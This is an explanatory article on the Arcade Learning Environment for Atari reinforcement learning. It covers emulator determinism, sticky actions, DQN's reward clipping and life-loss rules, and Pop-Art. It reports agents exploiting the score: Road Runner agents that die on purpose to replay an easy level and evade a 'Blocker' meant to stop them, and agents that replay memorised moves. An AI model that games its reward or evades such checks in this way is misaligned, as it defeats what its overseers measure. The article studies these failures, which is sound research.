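# Determinism exploits and sticky actions in the Arcade Learning Environment

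## Why every Atari game replays identically in the emulator

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Researchers use it to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the ALE, the reward is game points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented it as a test of general competence because the games differ widely, people find them hard enough to be interesting, and no AI researcher designed them. The journal version followed in 2013, and hundreds of papers have since reported scores on the ALE.

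In the original ALE, sending the same joystick moves from the start of a game produced the same screens and the same score every time. A program could therefore score well by repeating a stored list of moves without reacting to the screen. Researchers later changed the rules of training and testing to prevent this, most prominently with "sticky actions", which make the emulator occasionally repeat the previous move instead of the one the program has just chosen. It is hard to tell how much the published scores depended on stored moves, because a score alone does not show how a program earned it.

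### Randomness borrowed from the player

The Atari 2600 has a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory, and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kB of game code. A game stores everything it has to track, such as the player's position, the remaining lives, and the time until the next enemy appears, in those 1,024 bits and a handful of registers and timers. The console draws 60 frames a second and has no separate memory for the picture; *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) points out that each frame follows from the rest of the machine's state. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is up or down, so the player has 18 possible inputs, including doing nothing.

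Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) write in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the Atari console had "no source of entropy", meaning it had no unpredictable input from which a game could generate random numbers.

So programmers generated random-looking numbers with arithmetic, commonly using a linear feedback shift register, which is one or a few bytes that the game scrambles by a fixed rule whenever it needs a new number. *Pitfall redux* (Trenholme, 2013) gives C code for the rule in *Pitfall!*. The game combines the bits in positions 7, 5, 4 and 3 of a byte with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. It then shifts the byte one place to the left and puts the result in the gap on the right. Starting from 1, the register runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 71, 142, 28, and goes through all 255 non-zero bytes before it repeats. The numbers look random after the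 first few steps, but starting from 1 always produces the same sequence.

Any real variation has to come from the starting value, the seed, which the console did not supply. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge. To get around this, programmers advanced the register once per frame from power-on, including during the title screen. Because a person takes an unpredictable amount of time to start playing, the register's value at that point is also unpredictable. Other games used the player's moves in a similar way. Pseudo-random numbers drove the bat in *Adventure*, which steals objects and hides them around the map, and made the enemies in *River Raid* less predictable.

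In *do emulators nullify randomization routines*, accousticguitar (2007) put the question to a forum of people who still write games for the 2600. One of them, TROGDOR, gave the example of *Hunt the Wumpus*, where a player who waits 600 frames before pressing the button gets a completely different maze from one who waits 601. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, so nobody can reliably aim for a particular one. But TROGDOR had also found that if the player holds the button down while the game starts up, the first maze is the same every time.

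A learning program starts every game on the same frame, without a delay at the title screen, so the register holds the same value at the start. If the program also repeats its moves, the same "random" events follow.

The claim that the physical console has "no source of entropy" is slightly too strong. Another poster in the same thread reported that the timer chip seemed to give a random value when a game read it at power-on. The same test did not give a random value in Stella, the emulator inside the ALE, although *Berzerk*, which reads the same chip, did work there. The forum thread *Register With Random Value On Startup* also notes that the console's memory is in an unknown state at power-on, which is why programs clear it first. A careful game wiped most of this small amount of randomness, and the ALE removed the rest.

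### What the ALE does with a game

The ALE wraps the Stella emulator and turns each game into a loop. The program resets the game, receives a frame, sends one of the 18 actions, and gets back the next frame and a reward. Each frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. The reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame, and the ALE reads the score from a fixed place in the console's memory. The loop repeats until the game is over, typically when the player loses the last life, and one run from reset to finish is called an episode. The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) includes a complete agent that plays at random in about twenty lines of code, most of them set-up. Its core loop picks an action, sends it, and adds the reward to a running total.

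Users can also cap the length of an episode, which is necessary for a few games. In *Tennis*, for example, a program can prolong an episode forever by never serving. The first benchmark stopped every episode after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames. With the speed limit off, the emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than a person plays, so a program can play many games quickly.

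Each game's single starting state comes from the way the ALE resets it. Instead of the console's own reset switch, the ALE uses a separate "system reset". The manual, which the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page continues today, says this avoids odd cases such as a player restarting the game through button presses. Machado and colleagues explain in an appendix that, depending on the game, resetting the emulator can still leave different values in timers, registers and memory, so that the game starts from one of several configurations. The ALE contains code that suppresses these differences and guarantees one starting configuration.

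The hardware accounts for only part of this determinism. The ALE's designers added the rest on purpose, for good reasons. Results are easier to check when other people can reproduce them exactly, and the ALE also served research on planning, in which a program saves the state of the game, tries a move, looks at what happens and returns to the saved state.

Machado and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. An environment is *deterministic* if the same action after the same history always gives the same observation. It is *reproducible* if it is deterministic, runs in episodes and always starts from the same configuration. A deterministic game that started from a different state each time would still vary between episodes. In a reproducible game, every episode starts from the same state $s_0$ and a fixed function gives each next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, so the actions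 $a_0, a_1, \dots$ determine every later state and the final score.

Machado and colleagues claim that "almost all games" are deterministic. Giacobbe and Kroening omit this small reservation, as does the Farama Foundation's current documentation. Its *Environments* page calls the games "entirely deterministic" and warns that an agent can reach top scores by memorising moves and ignoring the screen.

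### Playing with and without looking

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A *closed-loop* policy chooses each action based on what it observes, while an *open-loop* policy follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

A hypothetical *Space Invaders* script might move right for 40 frames, fire, move left for 25 frames, fire, and so on until the game ends. If it earns 180 points once, it will earn 180 points on every replay after a reset, with the same invader exploding on the same frame. If a single frame of doing nothing is added at the start, every later move comes a sixtieth of a second late. A shot that barely hit an invader can then miss, the surviving invader can drop a bomb, and the rest of the game can diverge arbitrarily far from the original. A closed-loop policy that moves away from bombs and shoots at whatever is overhead would lose almost no points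 from the same delay.

A program cannot find a good script by trying them all. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that, with 18 actions available on each of 60 frames, looking ahead a single second takes about $10^{75}$ simulation steps. But once a program happens to find a good script, storing it is trivial. Agents in the first benchmark acted once every five frames, so a full five-minute episode contains 3,600 decisions, which fit in less than 2 kB, about the size of the smallest cartridges.

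*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the danger as an algorithm that learns good trajectories by heart. A neural network that takes in the screen can do much the same without storing a list of moves. Because a reproducible game repeats the same pictures pixel for pixel, the network can tie each exact picture to the next move without learning anything general about bombs or invaders. Such a policy is technically closed-loop, but in the deterministic ALE its score may look just like that of a policy that copes with situations it has never met. Machado and colleagues make this their central complaint about the original platform. Some of the same researchers also built the Brute, a program that only exploits this determinism.

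### The terms in which Atari papers report results

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in the ALE the plain return is the final score. Most agents train on a discounted version, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward more the further away it is. The first benchmark used γ = 0.999 with 12 decisions a second, so a point 1,000 decisions (about 83 seconds) away counted for roughly 0.37 of an immediate point. Researchers still judge agents on the undiscounted score, but they keep discounting in training because agents tend to score better with it in practice.

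A *value function* estimates the return still to come. Its usual form in Atari work, the action-value function $q(s, a)$, gives the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the only reward ahead is a certain 10 points a hundred decisions away, and the discount factor is 0.999, the value is $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9. Determinism makes these estimates much easier to learn. In the original ALE, an agent could learn what a move led to by trying it once, instead of the many tries it would need if outcomes varied.

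Agents also need a way to try moves that do not currently look best. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Bellemare and colleagues set ε to 0.05, or about 180 random moves in a full-length episode. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) describes a common later choice, which is to start with entirely random play and lower ε to 0.01 over the first million frames. Papers differ on whether they keep the random moves during testing, which matters because a random move also disrupts a stored script.

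*Frame skip* means holding each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, usually 4 or 5, which makes learning simpler and faster. With a frame skip of 4, the agent makes 15 decisions a second. *Frame stacking* gives the agent the last few frames, commonly 4, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so papers put them on a common scale. The *human-normalised score* is

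$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

with random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. In a game where random play earns 200 points and the human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 stands at 50%. A good deal hangs on who the human is. Farebrother and Castro note that the standard reference figures come from a single expert player, whose average scores the field has gone on using. Bellemare and colleagues had been wary of human scores altogether, partly because people often play without trying to get the most points.

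### Holding one button down

The first benchmark already gave reason for caution about what a score proves. Alongside five learning methods, Bellemare and colleagues tested three agents that learn nothing. Random picks a random action on every frame. Const repeats one action for the whole episode, and Perturb takes a fixed action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The published scores for Const and Perturb use the best fixed action for each game. For some games, the benchmark also includes the average score over five episodes of a human beginner who had never used an Atari 2600.

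These are the results for the five games on which the researchers tuned their methods:

| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Best learner | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 | 156 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 996 | 755 | 929 | – |
| Freeway | 0 | 21 | 22.5 | 19.1 | – |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 245 | 270.5 | 250 | – |

In three of the five games, an agent that does not learn beat every learning agent. The learning methods did better across the full set, coming out ahead in 40 of 55 games. The other 15 include *Double Dunk*, *Journey Escape* and *Tennis*, where the best policy was to do nothing and so avoid losing points.

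On *Asterix*, Const, which holds one direction or button for the whole game, scored 650 points against the beginner's 620. With this beginner as the reference, the formula above puts Const at 109% of human performance, which makes the best learner's 211% less impressive. However, the beginner was a weak reference, and Const had the advantage of having the best of 18 actions picked after the fact, which no player gets.

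In the full results, all 55 Const scores are whole numbers, while most of the Random averages have a fraction. The emulator's identical replays would produce this pattern, but so would running each action only once.

Not all of these scores depend on determinism. In *Freeway*, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, and holding one direction, presumably "up", accomplishes much of that even if the cars' timing varies between games. *Asterix* is less clear. Random moves one time in twenty lowered the best fixed action's score from 650 to 338, possibly by breaking its timing or simply by leaving the character in a worse part of the screen. On *Seaquest*, random moves helped. The best Perturb policy, which used no information from the screen, scored 451, nearly three times the beginner's 156. Its random moves differed from game to game, so it cannot have earned that score by replaying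 one exact sequence and did not need a deterministic emulator.

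## Reward clipping and life-loss signals in DQN, 2013 to 2015

The program DQN (deep Q-network) drew wide attention to Atari games as a test of learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). In 2015, DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* and tested it on 49 games.

Two of DQN's training rules changed the signal the agent learned from. Reward clipping replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1. Life-loss termination, added in the 2015 version, treated the loss of one life as the end of the episode. Both rules were meant to aid training, not to address the emulator's determinism. A stored list of moves earns the same score whether or not an agent trains under these rules. The rules still affect published scores because they change which behaviour an agent learns.

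### How DQN learns

DQN converts each screen frame to grey, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels, crops it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area, and stacks the last four squares. The 2013 network passes this stack through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture to pick out local patterns, and then through a layer of 256 units. The 2015 network has three convolutional layers.

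The network estimates the value $q(s, a)$ of every action the game allows in a single pass. The first seven games each allowed between 4 and 18 actions. DQN picks among the actions with the ε-greedy rule. In 2013, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and stayed there.

The agent chose a new action every fourth frame in every game except *Space Invaders*. The lasers in that game blink, and at a frame skip of 4 they were invisible on every frame the agent received, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 3. This was the only setting they changed between games.

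After each action, DQN stores a record of what was on the screen, what it did, what reward it got and what was on the screen next. These records go into a *replay memory*, which in 2013 held the most recent million. DQN then draws 32 records at random and computes a target for each one:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ended} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

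Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The target combines the reward the agent received with the network's estimate of the best return the agent can get from $s'$. DQN adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current estimate, $(y - q(s, a))^2$.

Suppose the network values an action at 4, the action earns a reward of 1, and the network values the best action in the next state at 5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The estimate is 1.95 below the target, so the update raises it slightly. Over millions of updates, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the rewards that followed.

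Drawing randomly from memory solves two problems. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would mean many updates on almost the same example. The agent's current policy also determines which frames it sees next. If it starts to move left more often, most new frames come from the left side of the screen, and the network can get stuck in a poor policy or fail to converge. Drawing from a million records mixes data from older and newer policies, and it also lets the agent use each record many times.

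The same network supplies both the estimate and part of the target, so each update also shifts the target for the next one. To deal with this, the 2015 version added a *target network*, a copy of the main network that DQN uses to compute the $\max$ term and refreshes only periodically. This keeps the targets fixed between refreshes.

### What DQN scored

These are the average scores from 2013. The column for earlier learners leaves out an evolutionary method that the researchers judged on its single best episode.

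| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games and fell far short on the last three. The expert's figure is the median score after about two hours of practice on each game, far above the beginner's score in the first ALE benchmark. On *Seaquest*, DQN's human-normalised score is just under 6% when measured against the expert, but would be more than 3,000% against the beginner.

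Mnih and colleagues tested DQN with one move in twenty chosen at random, which makes it hard to earn a good average score by repeating one exact sequence of moves. The 2015 evaluation also began each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions.

The 2015 version trained for 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, compared with 10 million frames in 2013. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), the blog post announcing the results, reports that DQN did better than previous machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of them. This is a weaker claim than "human-level" suggests, since an agent at 76% still loses to the professional and the claim allows much lower scores on nearly half of the games. Other researchers were impressed that one network design with one group of settings had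 learned all 49 games.

### Every reward becomes plus or minus one

Using the same settings for every game is difficult because games award points on very different scales. Each rally in *Pong* changes the score by one point, while eating one ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600. DQN makes larger updates when its errors are larger, and the errors grow with the rewards. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's weights, and a rate that suits *Pong* would make the weights change wildly in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

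Reward clipping removes the difference in scale. During training, DQN uses

$$r_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the score rises} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same} \\ -1 & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

With γ = 0.99, an agent that scored at every decision would have a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, the largest action value possible in any game with clipped rewards. The 2015 version also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1.

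According to Machado and colleagues, some agents in the first ALE benchmark divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received, instead of clipping rewards. This preserves the proportions between rewards within a game, but it relies on the first reward being typical. If an agent's first reward came from a 10-point pellet, it would still have to learn from a reward of 160 for a 1,600-point ghost.

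Clipping throws the proportions away. In the usual scoring of *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points, and four ghosts eaten in a row earn 200, 400, 800 and 1,600:

| | Game points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four ghosts in a row | 3,000 | 4 |
| Five pellets | 50 | 5 |

An agent that learns from clipped rewards therefore values five pellets above four ghosts worth sixty times as many points, if it can get either equally soon. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) give a pellet as 25 points, which changes the ratio, but the ghosts are still worth more. They say that clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much.

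Mnih and colleagues acknowledged this drawback when they introduced the rule. They clipped rewards only during training and tested their agents on the unmodified games, so the reported scores are real game points. If clipping leads an agent to ignore ghosts, its reported score will be lower.

### Training on the real score

In 2016 nobody knew whether clipping raised or lowered DQN's scores overall. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, every earlier DQN variant had clipped its rewards, and none of the papers proposing them had examined how this affected performance or behaviour.

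Turning reward clipping off does not work, because the size of the network's updates then varies too much between games for any single learning rate to suit them all. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that, in an ordinary network, doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. They measured typical update sizes on 57 games with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one network to choose the best next action and another to value it. The typical size varied between games by a factor of more than a million without clipping, and still by almost ten thousand with it.

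Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, learns the scale of each game while the agent plays. It keeps a running average μ of the targets and a running measure σ of their spread. The network learns the rescaled target $(y - \mu)/\sigma$, and the program recovers the value in game points by multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ.

The difficulty is that μ and σ keep moving. Suppose that μ is 0 and σ is 10, and that the network outputs 3 for some action, which means 30 points. The agent then eats its first ghost, and σ jumps to 100. The same output of 3 would now mean 300 points, and every other prediction would be ten times too large as well. Pop-Art corrects the final layer at the moment it changes the scale. If $w$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and bias, it sets

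$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

In the example, this makes the output 0.3, and 0.3 × 100 is still 30 points. The name Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a simple task, in which a small network had to read binary numbers up to 1,023 but received the number 65,535 once every thousand examples. Pop-Art did much better than either an ordinary network or rescaling alone. The ordinary network needed such a low learning rate to stay stable when the large number appeared that it barely learned the small ones. Rescaling alone sped up learning but spoiled the predictions for small numbers after each large one.

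On Atari, it brought typical update sizes for 95% of the games into a band between roughly 1 and 20. Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained on unclipped rewards for 200 million frames and compared the scores with published results for Double DQN with clipping:

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
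| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its human-normalised score rose from 36% to 70%. Its score in *Pong* hardly changed, as expected, because the game's rewards are already +1 and −1. Scores in *Star Gunner*, *Wizard of Wor* and *Chopper Command* fell sharply, to below the level of random play.

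In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent pursued the real score but earned less in the long run than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game on to the next level. The clipped agent played more safely, ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a point twelve seconds away counts for about a sixth of an immediate one, so the agent takes the big reward now and gives little weight to the harder level that follows.

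The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4%. Van Hasselt and colleagues also report a mean difference of +34%, but the mean depends heavily on how the games are scaled. On *Video Pinball*, the human beat random play by only 1,411 points, so on the ordinary human-normalised scale the loss on that one game would outweigh the gains on all the others combined. The median is the safer summary, and it suggests that clipping made little difference to DQN's typical result, though it greatly raised scores on some games and greatly lowered them on others.

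Clipping mattered more for agents that had no other way to handle different reward scales. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports tests of IMPALA, a DeepMind agent, trained on all 57 games together. Plain IMPALA reached a median human-normalised score of about 60% with clipped rewards, but almost zero without clipping. With Pop-Art, another way to handle reward scales, the median was 110% with clipping and 101% without. Training on all the games together is a harder test of scale than DQN's separate training on each game, because one network has to handle the rewards of both *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

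Researchers still use Pop-Art, an adaptive scaling method, as a point of comparison. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) includes a test of it on Catch, a game much simpler than any on the Atari, with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. At the largest scale, a standard learning method scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. At the normal scale, Pop-Art lowered the score slightly, from 0.993 to 0.975. At the smallest scale, the method stayed close to random play with or without Pop-Art.

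### When losing a life ends the episode

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and in the first ALE benchmark an episode ended only when the player lost the last one. The 2015 version of DQN ended a training episode at every lost life, but test episodes still lasted for the whole game.

The effect comes through the target in DQN's update rule, which leaves out all future value when an episode ends. Suppose that an agent loses a life, that the death itself changes no points, and that the network values the start of the next life at 50. With γ = 0.99:

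| Training rule | Target for the move that led to the death |
|---|---|
| Episode continues | 0 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 |
| Life loss ends the episode | 0 |

If staying alive would also have led to a state worth 50, the first rule gives the fatal move the same target as the safe one. Losing a life reduces future reward because the game will end sooner, but while spare lives remain, that loss usually lies too far ahead to affect the agent's choice. At 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away is 900 decisions away, and a discount factor of 0.99 per decision multiplies it by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001.

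The argument for the life-loss signal is that it shows an agent immediately what losing a life means. Machado and colleagues agree that an agent often has trouble learning this when episodes end only when the game is over.

An agent trained with the life-loss signal also learns to act as if every life were the last, even though the game continues after a life is lost. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) found in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that this can badly hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Most published agents had average scores close to zero.

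Bellemare and colleagues used an agent called A3C+, which adds a bonus to the reward whenever the screen looks unfamiliar. The bonus is $0.01 / \sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}$, where $\hat{N}$ estimates how often the agent has met a similar screen. A completely new screen earns 0.1, and one it has met a hundred times earns 0.001. (A3C+ also clips rewards, after adding the bonus, so the bonus has no effect at a moment when the agent scores a point.)

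After 200 million frames in a version of the ALE with some randomness, A3C+ averaged 142.5 points with the life-loss signal and 1,127 without it. Its best score was 500 with the signal and 3,600 without. A likely reason is that the agent loses lives while exploring those rooms. If it treats each death as the end of the episode, it gives no value to rewards it could still earn on its next life.

The evidence is thin, however. Bellemare and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, and their figures are inconsistent. They give the same average, 273.7, for the deterministic ALE with and without the life-loss signal, which looks like a misprint. Their main results table also lists the score of 142.5 under a setting they describe as having no life-loss signal. The difference may well be real, but it comes from one unusual game and an agent built for exploration. They also accept that the signal helps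 agents reach high scores in some other games.

### Dying on purpose in *Road Runner*

In *Road Runner*, the player runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on preventing dangerous actions during training, describes agents that learn to get themselves killed at the right moment so that they can replay part of the first level. The second level takes a long time to master, so the agents earn more from repeating the first.

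The two training rules give opposite advice here. Suppose that the network values replaying the stretch of the first level at 50 and going on to the second level at 20:

| Choice | Target, episode continues | Target, life loss ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Die and replay the first level | 49.5 | 0 |
| Survive and go on | 19.8 | 19.8 |

An agent that is still poor at the second level learns to die if it is trained without the life-loss signal. The signal teaches it to keep playing, which gives it the practice it needs. The benchmark measures points rather than survival, so whether the signal raises the agent's score depends on how good the agent becomes at the second level before training stops.

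*Trial without Error* also describes an attempt to prevent the trick directly. The researchers defined every death on the first level as a catastrophe and gave the agent a "Blocker", a second neural network that learned from examples which actions to stop. This did not fully solve the problem, because the agent could explore at random, find ways of dying that didn't resemble the Blocker's examples, and then learn the same trick in a new form.

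The exploit comes from the way *Road Runner* awards points and restarts levels, and it would also work on the original console. Bellemare and colleagues list the game among eight in which simple random exploration tends to find a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without playing the game as intended. The eight also include *Seaquest*, *Beam Rider* and *Kung-Fu Master*.

A high score on *Road Runner* does not prove that an agent used the trick of dying on purpose. Machado and colleagues list Double DQN among the agents trained with the life-loss signal, which removes the reason to do so. In the published results that van Hasselt and colleagues used, Double DQN scored 44,127 on this game, and the human scored 7,845.

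### Whether an agent should know about lives

Machado and colleagues object to the life-loss signal for a different reason. The ALE tests general competence, and the number of lives left is game-specific information. A person can find it on the screen and work out what it means, and Machado and colleagues think a general agent should have to do the same. Because it was also unclear whether the signal helped, they recommended in 2017 that episodes end only when the game ends.

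Clipping needs only the score, which every agent receives anyway, and the rule is the same in every game. It is still open to a similar complaint because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, it assumes that in Atari games scoring often is nearly as good as scoring a lot. Machado and colleagues note that almost all ALE agents rescale rewards somehow, and they do not ask researchers to stop.

By 2016, according to Bellemare and colleagues, the ALE gave no life-loss signal by default. A year later, Machado and colleagues found that training with the signal and training without it were both still common, and agents published in the 2020s still differ on this. Two papers can therefore report scores on the same game, in the same points, when only one of the agents was trained with a life-loss signal.

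## Agents that scored by replaying a fixed sequence, 2013 to 2015

By 2015, researchers had built several agents that scored by replaying stored moves. On most games, these agents beat the learning methods in the first ALE benchmark.

### Networks that could not see the screen

In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014), Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues trained neural networks on 61 games by a process modelled on natural selection. For each game, they started with 100 networks, let each play one episode, and bred the next 100 mainly from the high scorers. They ran this for 150 generations, or 15,000 episodes. One episode was enough to judge a network because the ALE was deterministic, so a second would have gone exactly the same way.

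NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) was the most successful of the four evolutionary methods. It starts with simple networks and evolves both their layout and the strength of their connections.

Some networks received the positions of objects on the screen, identified from pictures of the objects that the researchers had collected by hand. Others received only noise, a 16 by 21 grid of random values. The program generated the noise from a fixed seed, so the same series of grids appeared in every episode.

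A network that receives only noise cannot react to a bullet. It can learn, however, that the grid which always appears on step 400 goes with pressing the button. The noise then acts as a clock, and the network plays a fixed sequence of moves. Hausknecht and colleagues included these networks to find out how far memorising alone could get. The table compares them with NEAT networks that received objects, and with the best learning method on each game in Bellemare and colleagues' 2013 benchmark:

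| Game | Random | Best learner, 2013 | NEAT with objects | NEAT with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 14,130 | 16,871 | 253,986 | 426,194 |
| Private Eye | −690 | 684 | 1,926 | 14,413 |
| Elevator Action | 4,027 | 3,221 | 32,820 | 31,120 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 553 | 19,544 | 87,340 | 57,820 |
| Road Runner | 43 | 68 | 9,600 | 7,440 |
| Kangaroo | 53 | 1,622 | 12,800 | 1,280 |
| Bank Heist | 17 | 191 | 380 | 106 |

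On *Video Pinball*, the networks that could not see the ball scored more than seven times 56,851, the best human score the researchers could find. In *Elevator Action*, the evolved agents found a loop of timed jumps and ducks that earns points indefinitely, so only the 50,000-frame episode limit capped their score. An agent that cannot see can use such a loop as long as the bullets always arrive at the expected times.

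NEAT with noise beat the best learner on 49 of the 54 games that both papers scored in the same way, but the comparison favors NEAT. Its figures are the scores of the best network after 150 generations, in games of up to 14 minutes. The learners' figures are averages over 500 test episodes of at most five minutes, after training on a third as many episodes as NEAT. Hausknecht and colleagues claim only that the noise networks were comparable to the earlier learners and far better than random play.

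NEAT usually scored higher with input from the game. It did better with objects than with noise on 46 of the 61 games, worse on 13, and the same on two. The researchers conclude that the networks with objects had learned general ideas about the games that were more useful than a memorised sequence. This is plausible, but the higher scores don't rule out that these networks had tied each exact arrangement of objects to a move.

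The results with raw pixels are more worrying. Only HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that sets the connections of a much larger one, could handle them. It tended to do better with pixels than with noise, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the scores gave no firm evidence that seeing the screen improved its play.

### Disturbing a memorised game

In a January 2015 workshop paper, Hausknecht and Stone tested whether two evolved agents depended on exact repetition by disturbing the games slightly and checking whether their scores held up. Memorizing-NEAT came from the earlier study and had evolved on fully deterministic games. They do not specify whether it received objects or noise as input. Randomized-NEAT evolved on the same games, but with a random action on one frame in 200, or about one every 3.3 seconds. Without any disturbance, memorizing-NEAT scored higher.

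The aim was to find a kind of noise that lowers memorizing-NEAT's scores and leaves randomized-NEAT's alone. Hausknecht and Stone tried three kinds on all 61 games:

| Noise | Memorizing-NEAT | Randomized-NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 499 "do nothing" actions at the start | Score changed on every game except *Pitfall!* | Large loss |
| Random actions | Drastic loss, even at one frame in 200 | More loss than with repeated actions |
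| Repeated actions | About as much loss as with random actions | Very little loss |

The delay at the start lasts up to eight seconds, after which the agent has full control. A similar delay soon became a common test rule. On *Pitfall!*, memorizing-NEAT scored zero with and without the delay, so no effect could be measured there. Hausknecht and Stone judged this kind of noise too harsh because it hurt both agents.

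But randomized-NEAT may not be a fair control, because it had trained with random actions but apparently always from the same starting state. The experiment cannot show whether its loss occurred because eight seconds of standing still leaves any player in a bad position, or because randomized-NEAT had memorised the opening of each game and only afterwards chose its actions in response to the game.

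If one action in 200 were random, a five-minute game would contain about 90 random actions, the first after a few seconds on average. From then on, the game would differ from the one a memorising agent had learned, and the rest of its sequence would no longer fit. Since so little noise was enough to disrupt memorised play, Hausknecht and Stone suggested that researchers could lower the usual rate of one random action in 20 and let their agents score higher.

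With repeated actions, the emulator sometimes performs the agent's last action for an extra frame. If a player is moving right towards a ladder, one more frame of moving right does little harm, and an agent that watches the screen can correct it on the next frame. An agent replaying a memorised sequence cannot. This kind of noise met the criterion best, and it is the forerunner of sticky actions. It has no effect on an agent that holds one button down for the whole game, such as Const in the first benchmark, but this exception is harmless because such an agent does not depend on exact timing.

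The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single evaluation of each game, with one agent of each type. Hausknecht and Stone also present the scores as box plots over all 61 games, without figures for individual games.

They also saw a practical difficulty with building either random or repeated actions into the ALE. If the emulator silently replaces an agent's action, the agent learns from a false record of what it did. Reporting the replacement would require a more complicated interface for every agent. For random actions, they settled for encouraging researchers to apply and report a standard rate themselves. In the longer run, they hoped for two-player games, where the opponent would be the source of unpredictability.

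### A tree of everything tried so far

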